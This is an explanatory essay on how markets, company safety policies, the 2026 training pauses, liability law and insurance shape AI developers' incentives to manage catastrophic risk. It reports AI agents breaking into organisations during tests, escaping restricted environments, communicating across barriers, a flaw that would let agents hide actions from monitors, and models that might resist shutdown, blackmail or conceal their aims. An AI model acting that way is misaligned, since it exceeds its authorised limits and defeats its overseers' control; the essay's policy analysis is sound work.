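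But Amodei doesn't say which practices rivals copied, or what they gave up to copy them. A company will adopt a cheap testing method that helps with hiring much more readily than it will delay a model for four months. Mowshowitz also suspects that some candidates mention X mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much X matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

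His larger objection is still that Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race. That could be worthwhile if the safety practices at the "top" were good enough, but he considers them woefully inadequate. Amodei says the strategy works to some extent even for a company that is behind, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to run both races. Yet Anthropic said "you can't do safety from second place" in its response to the voluntary safety accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September, according to a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. The case for staying in front depends on how much influence the company would lose by slipping to second, which nobody has measured.

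Anthropic doesn't expect the market alone to ensure AI safety. One of the five goals it lists in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is for AI safety to become "a universal practice backstopped by law".

### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus describing the main risks to its business. Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them for its listing in June. Anthropic warned that its models could resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also said it could give no assurance that its efforts to reduce the dangers would succeed, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

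The number of pages is a poor measure of how worried the company is. Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. After reading the whole document, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated misalignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Anthropic also told investors that its plans depend on AI that helps build better AI, and that it would lose to its rivals without this.

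Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic sold 956 million, far more than it had originally planned, at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had hoped for (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). The shares closed 17% higher on the first day. Prospective buyers had earlier cut their estimates of the company's value from as much as $2 trillion to as little as $1.1 trillion, but that followed a briefing on its finances and a fall in technology shares. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst, told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to grow.

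The market's response to Anthropic's six-week delay looks more encouraging, though other factors may have contributed to it. On 30 November the shares opened about 5% up and closed 15.9% up, at $106.45. Index funds had to buy them that day because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes. Investors had also heard rumours of strong November sales, and they already knew about part of the delay because the prospectus had mentioned postponing the training of a new model by more than a month. The rise suggests that a short delay doesn't worry shareholders while existing products keep selling, but it isn't evidence that they would accept a long one.

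Shareholders who objected couldn't do much, because the founders collectively hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Outside investors therefore can't force them to release a model or to hold one back. But the founders have a large financial interest themselves. They own about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the listing price, and would together lose about $1.5 billion for every 1% fall in the shares.

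### Why extinction has no effect on the price

Mowshowitz observes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will perform identically. Suppose an investor expects $100 in Anthropic shares to become $130 and $100 in government bonds to become $105, as long as humanity survives. If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, the average payoffs fall to $117 and $94.50. Both fall by a tenth, so the shares remain the better investment by the same proportion. Selling them wouldn't make the investor any safer. This is Tan's cancellation effect, applied to two investments instead of two developers. A buyer who fears extinction might decide to save less and spend more, but has no financial reason to prefer the shares of a safer company.

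A customer who buys from the most careful developer faces the same risk of extinction as one who buys from the least careful, so that risk gives customers little reason to choose the careful one. Insurers also have little reason to charge careless developers more for it, because they set prices by the claims they expect to pay, and nobody could file a claim after extinction.

Markets improve most products through repeated failure. A car's brakes fail, drivers buy other makes, and the manufacturer fixes the brakes or goes out of business. This works when customers can see the harm and the company survives long enough to lose sales and change its design. Extinction doesn't meet either condition. Commercial incentives are most likely to reduce the risk of extinction if ordinary and catastrophic faults have the same causes, because a developer who fixes the ordinary faults for its customers would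 then also prevent the catastrophic ones. That may be true of a model that misunderstands what people want. But a system that hid a different aim until nobody could stop it would seem to customers to work well until then, and it would earn its developer as much as a safe one.

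## Companies' own safety policies and whether they held

Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a policy for handling dangerous models. No law then required these policies and no outsider could enforce them, so any restraint depended on the companies' own motives.

### How an if-then policy works

All three policies use if-then commitments. The company decides in advance that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, it will put certain safeguards in place before going further.

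OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, breaking into computer systems, and improving AI itself. It sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a Critical model in cybersecurity can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

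Staff then test the model, but they don't have to be certain that it has crossed the threshold before the company tightens safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help somebody make a biological weapon.

The test results determine which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI must have them in place before it releases a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. Senior managers decide whether the safeguards are good enough after an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and a board committee can overrule the managers.

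OpenAI went through these steps with Astra in the summer of 2026. In August, early evidence suggested that the model might be Critical, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI stopped much of its work on Astra until that work could meet a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice-president of research and safety, said staff would have to wait as long as that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and described the safeguards, and it began the release two days later.

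The policy therefore stopped work that would otherwise have continued. But an if-then policy is meant to settle safeguards before a product's release depends on them, and OpenAI settled these when Astra was nearly ready to sell.

The attack on Hugging Face exposed another weakness in OpenAI's policy, which concentrated on what might happen after release. The agents carried out the attack during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests so that it could measure what they were capable of. It later moved safeguards to earlier stages of development, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*.

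### What each company does about careless rivals

Each of the three policies has a clause about competitors.

| | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3, February 2026 | 2, April 2025 (OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026) | 3, September 2025 |
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the AI, automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
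| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior managers, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Internal safety and compliance councils |
| If rivals are less careful | It may stop holding back once it has lost its lead | It may lower its safeguards, but must stay more protective than the rival | It may not adopt some measures unless others do |

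Anthropic says it will delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. Google DeepMind says its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others in the field "adopt similar protocols", because some measures do little for society unless everyone takes them.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that the overall risk would not rise much. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, and reported that the change split safety experts, some of whom praised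 the company for publishing the update at all.

OpenAI's conditions are stricter than they first appear, but they become easier to meet as other companies release dangerous models. The first company to release a model that helps people hack power stations adds a lot of risk. The second adds less, because the people who want such a model already have one. If companies consider only the risk their own release adds, every company after the first can truthfully say it adds little, so the least careful developer sets the standard for the others.

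In a stag hunt, where each developer does best by copying the other, a clause that commits a company to be careful as long as its rivals are careful could hold a pause together. This works only if each developer can see what the others are doing, and the policies give outsiders little means of checking. Each company also judges for itself whether a rival has been careless enough to release it from its promise.

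### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's original policy was the strictest of the three. The company promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and it presented this as a commitment to pause if its safety work fell behind. But from October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was passing the same threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic would then add little to the danger. To do so, it would have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to regulate.

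Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the promise with conditions. Anthropic will delay if it has a significant lead and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to match its competitors' safety efforts. If it isn't ahead and its competitors are careless, it no longer has to stop. In exchange, it publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a "roadmap" of its planned safety work.

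Anthropic argued that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were advancing quickly. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and admitted that the science of testing hadn't given it the clear answers it had hoped for in 2023.

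The change matches what the race models would predict. In the earlier example from Tan's model, where the prize is worth 5, a developer should hold back while it is safely ahead and deploy when its rival catches up. The new clause allows roughly that. The old promise required Anthropic to hold back even after a rival caught up, when doing so would have given up the prize without making Anthropic any safer.

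This clause shows that Anthropic, the company least willing to trust market pressure, couldn't keep a promise that went against its own interests, or at least decided not to find out whether it could. It doesn't prove that Anthropic acted out of self-interest, because a selfless company that thought itself safer than its rivals might write the same clause.

Critics objected more to the policy's vagueness than to its logic. "Significant lead" has no numerical definition, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has such a lead. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, told TIME that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) appeared amid a wider loss of confidence in the company. In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety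 declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

Yet Anthropic didn't become noticeably more reckless when it weakened its promise. It began holding back Mythos the month the new policy took effect, and did not release it generally until June. The written commitment was a poor guide to what the company would do, in this case because the company did more than the commitment required.

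California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this, which thezvi takes as evidence that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". OpenAI did something similar in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, though OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and notes that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Keeping stricter commitments outside the legally required document lets a company promise more, but also lets it change those commitments later.

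### Who can put safety ahead of profit

How well a safety policy holds depends on who can insist that the company follow it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to extend that power beyond shareholders.

Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company. An ordinary company's directors can also turn down profit, but they may have to defend the decision as good for shareholders in the end. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to do so, but hardly anyone can force them to use it. In Delaware, where most large American companies register, only shareholders can sue over the balance, and only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth. People who fear extinction but own no shares therefore cannot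 sue. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary company.

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees own no shares in the company and can choose a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority, which could replace the chief executive. But the trust's founding rules let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has to consult the trustees when it changes its safety policy, so they either agreed with the 2026 rewrite or objected without stopping it.

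OpenAI restructured in October 2025, giving the non-profit OpenAI Foundation about a quarter of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. Under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety questions.

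The committee's formal power to stop a model is a strong check, stronger than anything a normal company has. But if it stopped a valuable model against the managers' wishes, it could face the same pressure from staff and investors that brought Altman back in 2023.

Managers can also weaken a safeguard without changing the board. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders can't easily check who is right, which is itself a problem for a policy that relies on that team's judgement.

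These structures seem most useful for protecting a cautious chief executive from impatient investors, but they have not yet been shown to stop an incautious one.

### The pauses of 2026

The policies faced a much harder test from July 2026. After OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, other companies found that their own models had made similar attacks. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta's Muse attacked another company after a testing firm misconfigured its environment. Google disclosed in September, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*.

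OpenAI and Anthropic responded by stopping some of their work.

| Date (2026) | Company | What stopped | Trigger | Length | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra was Critical | Two weeks; the largest run stayed on hold until 28 August | New monitoring that uses about 20% extra computing power |
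| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Some higher-risk training environments, outside cyber tests, and work on new product features | Claude's break-ins during tests | Several weeks | About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | 11 days | A "real competitive cost", with no figure |
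| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Open-ended | None given |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | No incident | At least six weeks, from November to January | "Costly delays", according to Amodei |

Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the computing figure, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) gives the account of Anthropic's engineers. Each team that Anthropic moved had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, so the summer pause had conditions for ending as well as for starting.

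The pauses led to new safeguards. OpenAI now has monitoring that is meant to alert its security staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and to stop the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters, according to Fortune (2026). During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, and also found ways to communicate with each other across the barriers. OpenAI fixed what they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

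OpenAI alone judged that the repairs were good enough. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The review found several further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

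Anthropic's November delay is different because no accident forced it. Amodei says the company decided that its next model needed better security and alignment than it could provide at the time. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help build the next one, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company kept releasing models in the months before the pause, including updates to its top models, Fable and Mythos.

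### Do small disasters slow a race?

Many people have hoped that a limited AI disaster would frighten developers into slowing down. Tan calls this a "warning shot" and predicts that it won't work. He treats a warning shot as evidence that a catastrophe would be worse than people had thought. This raises D, but because of the cancellation effect, D doesn't affect the choice between deploying first and waiting. He thinks a warning shot would matter only if it led governments or companies to change the payoffs, for example by penalizing developers for unsafe deployment.

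The record fits parts of this. Both companies resumed work within weeks, and Axios observed in September that neither was stopping. The field did not slow down much either. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

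The slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic don't fit a prediction that developers won't pause at all. OpenAI slowed down before anyone had made it liable for anything, and Anthropic did so in November without even having had an incident.

Part of the explanation is that OpenAI learned from the 2026 incidents that its own systems were less under control than it had believed, which changes p rather than how bad a catastrophe would be. Tan's saviour premium shows why it matters whose p changes. Suppose two rivals each have a 10% risk, D is 100 and deployment costs 1, so each will deploy for a prize above 1.1. If an accident persuades one of them that its own risk is really 15%, it would be safer for everyone if the rival went first, and the developer that had the accident should hold back unless the prize is worth more than about 7.1. If the rival has the accident instead, the first developer has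 a reason to deploy even for a worthless prize. If both conclude that they are at 15%, the threshold rises only from 1.1 to 1.2.

In Tan's model, a warning shot in a developer's own laboratory can therefore slow that developer down, while one in a rival's laboratory speeds it up. This roughly fits what happened in the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic each paused after incidents involving their own models. But by September most of the leading developers had had such an incident, and it's hard to see why any of them would still think its rivals much safer.

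Small disasters also have consequences that fall only on the company responsible. A company whose agents break into other people's servers has to inform the victims (more than 100 organisations, in OpenAI's case) and faces angry customers and legislators. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. On 12 September Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. That night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise their proposals were just a bid to capture the regulators. After that, a voluntary pause had some political value even to a company that didn't fear extinction. Tan allows for this kind of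 change in the payoffs, although he expected liability rules to cause it, not the threat of them.

Still, these pauses are a weak test of his model. OpenAI's August and September stoppages lasted 25 days in total. If Anthropic has a three-month lead, a six-week delay leaves it ahead. Tan accepts that a developer can wait while it knows its rivals can't yet deploy, so pauses of this length are consistent with his model. The delays also served ordinary business interests. A company whose agents keep escaping has to fix its security whatever it thinks about superintelligence, and dropping GPT-6.1 Astra spared OpenAI's customers a product that didn't stay within its limits.

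Tan's model is about the last stage of a race, when the first system deployed wins nearly everything. Nobody believed that of any AI model released in 2026, so a developer that paused risked losing some sales and a few months, and could hope to recover both. A company that stayed paused after a rival overtook it, or held back a system it expected to decide the race, would be much better evidence against Tan. Amodei has more or less ruled out countries doing the equivalent. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, which is Anthropic's clause about rivals applied to countries.

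### The nuclear industry's example

The American nuclear power industry did learn to police itself after a frightening but limited accident. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, causing no immediate deaths. Before the end of the year, the companies that ran the country's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The title of the standard account, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes their situation. They believed that the public wouldn't distinguish between good and bad operators after another accident, so the worst-run plant in the country could close all the others.

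INPO sends teams of experienced engineers, many borrowed from other plants, to spend weeks inspecting each site. It grades every plant, and the chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting. Rees thinks that embarrassment in front of their peers moved them more than fines did. The most famous case is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the government shut down in 1987 after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then wrote a scathing letter about the company's management, and its chief executive soon retired.

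American reactors became much more reliable over the following decade, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government tightened its own rules at the same time.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members share information about threats, pay for some research and publish advice on testing. The Forum doesn't inspect or grade them, and it has no equivalent of Pate's letter to use against a company that falls short.

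AI developers share some of the nuclear industry's problem, because a serious accident at one of them could hurt them all. In the earlier example of five companies, the one that could prevent the accident for $3 billion won't pay on its own. But the other four stand to lose $8 billion between them, so they have a strong reason to press it to act, or even to contribute to the cost. INPO organised this kind of pressure among nuclear operators.

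AI lacks several conditions that made this work, however. American electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so a plant lost no customers by teaching its neighbour to run a reactor safely. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and their training methods are worth a great deal to rivals. Even the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI invited have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly, thezvi writes, because the companies have intellectual property to hide. Inspectors borrowed from a competitor would have a much harder time getting access.

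INPO also had a regulator behind it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom, so an operator that ignored its peers risked a shutdown. Every operator also needed insurance, and the industry's mutual insurer required its members to belong to INPO and considered INPO's grades when setting premiums. A badly run plant therefore paid more every year, even if it never had an accident.

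## Liability, insurance and deposits

The owners of a badly run nuclear plant pay higher premiums because they and their insurers would owe money to the victims of an accident. People can also sue AI developers for damages under tort law, the branch of civil law that covers most harms other than broken contracts, including those caused by careless drivers and faulty products.

The threat of a lawsuit can make a developer count harm to outsiders as its own cost. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of doing $1 billion of damage to outsiders, and $30 million of extra testing would prevent it. A developer that would have to pay for the damage expects to lose $100 million if it skips the tests, so it runs them, whereas a developer that would never have to pay saves $30 million by skipping them.

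Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be the main way to govern AI. He argues that it suits AI better than a tax. Governments can tax carbon dioxide because scientists can estimate the harm each ton does, but nobody can say how much danger a training run adds. When an accident happens, however, courts can often trace it to a particular company's system. Liability also leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which usually knows more than a regulator.

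### Harm too large to pay for

Nobody can sue after human extinction, but damages stop deterring additional harm long before that. A company worth $50 billion loses no more in a $5 trillion accident than in a $50 billion one, so the extra harm adds nothing to its expected costs. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay what it owes judgment-proof.

Insurance raises the limit only a little. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. At $10 million per life, that would cover about 1,000 deaths. At the same value per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing price, so selling the whole company would cover about 0.002% of that loss.

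Weil accepts that people who destroy the world also kill themselves, but he thinks this deters them less than bearing the full loss would. He wants developers to be as careful as they would be if they owned the world.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts normally award compensatory damages, which repay what the victim lost. They sometimes add punitive damages to punish or deter. Weil wants courts to use punitive damages when a survivable accident suggests that something much worse could have happened.

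He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. If the jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that catastrophe is $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million.

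The same calculation applies to larger accidents. Suppose a system causes $100 million of damage in a way that signals a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, which makes the expected uninsurable harm $10 billion. The developer would owe $100 million under ordinary damages, or $10.1 billion with Weil's addition. Weil has in mind events like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage but showed that the company couldn't reliably contain its agents.

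A system may cause several accidents, and they shouldn't all carry the full $10 billion. Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for dividing it:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

S is the plaintiff's share of the punitive damages, and N is the expected uninsurable harm, judged by what the developer should have known at deployment. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer could have expected to cause. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the chance of a catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce the chance of a catastrophe by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all the system's compensable harms.

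Suppose the system causes two accidents of $100 million each, one by deceiving its supervisors (EP = 1) and one by a bookkeeping error (EP = 0.2). With N at $10 billion, the victims of the deception receive $8.3 billion in punitive damages and the victims of the error $1.7 billion. Weil considers this weighting very important because a company might otherwise work hard to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the large risk.

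The formula can undercharge developers for unlikely accidents, depending on how CT is estimated. If the $100 million accident had only a 10% chance of happening, CT is $10 million and the award rises to $100 billion. The developer's average payment is then $10 billion, as it should be. But Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has actually done. That would make CT $100 million and the award $10 billion, so the developer would pay $1 billion on average, a tenth of the risk it created.

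### Proof, probabilities and bankruptcy

Under negligence, the usual rule, plaintiffs must first show that the company failed to take reasonable care. According to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), they must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the system doesn't count. Such a precaution is very hard to identify when even the developer doesn't know how to make its system safe.

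Weil would replace negligence with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The law already applies strict liability to some dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, the examples Weil gives in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to invent new precautions, whereas under negligence they are liable only for neglecting precautions that already exist.

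Punitive damages are harder to win. American courts require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on a disaster that didn't happen. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how far they can exceed the actual harm. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be acceptable, and the award in the $100 million example is a hundred times those damages. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but neither can waive the constitutional limit.

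Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously about that. In the same example, the award is $1 billion if the jury settles on 1 in 10,000 and $100 billion if it settles on 1 in 100. Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that juries' estimates would be so erratic that companies might consider hiring good lawyers a safer investment than safety work.

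Weil replies that every AI policy depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. He adds that mistakes don't matter much as long as they don't lean in one direction, but this is true only if the company can pay the full award. Suppose the right award is $10 billion, but half of all juries would award $2 billion and half $18 billion. A company with $12 billion would pay either $2 billion or, because bankruptcy limits the larger award, $12 billion. Its average payment would be $7 billion, which is $3 billion too low.

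Bankruptcy also limits how much extinction risk the scheme can cover. On the $80 quadrillion figure, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would cost a developer $80 billion, about what Anthropic raised in its listing. A one-in-50,000 chance would cost $1.6 trillion, more than the whole company was worth at the listing price. A higher risk would not increase what the company could pay, and some developers estimate that the danger from all AI is thousands of times higher than one in 50,000.

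Finally, Weil concedes that the scheme works badly if developers don't expect near misses, and a system that hides its aims until nobody can stop it might never produce one. Trout also doubts that suitable accidents will be easy to find.

### Tan's deposit

Tan instead proposes a rule that would collect the money before deployment. The first developer to deploy AGI would pay a deposit into an account controlled by an independent custodian, and would get it back once it had deployed safely. If it deployed without an independent safety certificate, it would forfeit the deposit whether or not anything went wrong.

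The leader's average payoff becomes

(1 − S)(1 − p)V − p(D + C) − I,

and the follower's payoff doesn't change. The shared loss D still cancels out when a developer compares leading with following, but C falls only on the leader and so affects the choice. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), deploying first is worthwhile only when V is greater than

(I + pC)/(1 − p).

Tan sets this equal to the threshold for a planner who cares about both players, (I + 2pD)/(1 − p), and finds that the deposit C must equal 2D, which is 200 with the earlier numbers (I = 1, p = 10%, D = 100). He admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin.

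But his equation doesn't match his rule. Under the rule, a developer that deploys without a certificate always loses its deposit. In the equation, it loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which has probability p. If the loss is certain, C replaces pC in the threshold, and the required deposit falls from 2D to 2pD, or from 200 to 20.

Tan also sets a more demanding target than he needs to close the suicide region. That region ends at the survival threshold, and reaching it takes half as much money as reaching the planner's threshold.

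| Target | Threshold for V | Deposit lost only if the system is unsafe | Deposit lost whenever there is no certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the suicide region | 12.2 | D = 100 | pD = 10 |
| Match the planner | 23.3 | 2D = 200 | 2pD = 20 |

A deposit also makes sense for extinction risk only if its forfeiture is certain, since losing it wouldn't matter to a developer who died in the catastrophe. Tan acknowledges that the trigger for forfeiture has to come before the catastrophe.

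Smaller deposits help too. In the earlier case where the prize is worth 5, deploying first yields −6.5 and following yields −10, so a developer certain to lose more than 3.5 by deploying first would prefer to wait. For very large disasters, developers may be unable to raise even the corrected sum, 2pD. If D is $10 trillion, that sum is $2 trillion when p is 10%, but $20 billion when p is 1 in 1,000, which the biggest developers could raise.

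The corrected rule depends heavily on the certificate. A developer with a certificate risks nothing extra by deploying, so its incentive to deploy first doesn't change. If the certifier approves a system that still has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the suicide region for that system is as wide as before. The deposit therefore penalizes developers for evading a safety test, and it can't be more effective than that test.

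Somebody also has to collect deposits from both American and Chinese developers. If only American developers had to pay, the threshold for a Chinese rival would stay at 1.1. Tan concedes that a developer might also willingly forfeit the money if winning gave it lasting control over everyone else, so he wants to combine deposits with sharing the prize.

### Compulsory insurance and catastrophe bonds

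Insurance turns a possible payment later into a certain payment now. Weil wants the law to require developers to carry liability insurance, with the required coverage increasing as their models' abilities become more dangerous. A developer could deploy only if an insurer agreed to cover it or its investors put up enough money instead. This would help with developers who don't believe in the danger, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk.

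Private insurers still have no reason to charge for extinction risk, so Trout wants the government to do it. Under his plan, developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk, and the government would cover disasters too large for private insurers. If a run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $10 billion. Trout notes that a government can't pay out after extinction either. But developers would already have paid the fee, so it would still discourage risk.

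To estimate the risk, the government would regularly survey outside experts and developers. It would pay people more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents earn the most by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. Developers would have a reason to play down the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee. He accepts that the method needs more testing.

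The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a precedent from American nuclear law, requires nuclear operators to buy insurance and caps what they owe beyond it. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, concludes that clear liability and compulsory insurance help direct money towards safer design, though they don't replace regulation. But the government based each plant's fee for extra cover on its maximum power output, so an operator couldn't lower the fee by being careful. Weil objects to the cap on liability, arguing that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to do this for very capable AI, so developers should bear the risk of the worst accidents.

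Catastrophe bonds are another way to fund cover. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive interest, but they lose the money if a specified event occurs. If they think a $1 billion bond has a 2% chance each year of being wiped out, they will want at least $20 million a year more than a safe bond pays. A developer that convinced them it had halved that chance could save about $10 million a year. Tan points to bonds that cover cyberattacks, which pay out when an incident passes a measurable threshold. Like private insurers, bond investors wouldn't charge for the risk of extinction.

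### The insurance market in 2025 and 2026

Actual insurance for AI falls far short of these plans. In 2026 the reinsurer Munich Re was offering up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. That is 0.5% of the $10 billion in the example. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the British AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Some people in the industry want the American government to provide a backstop.

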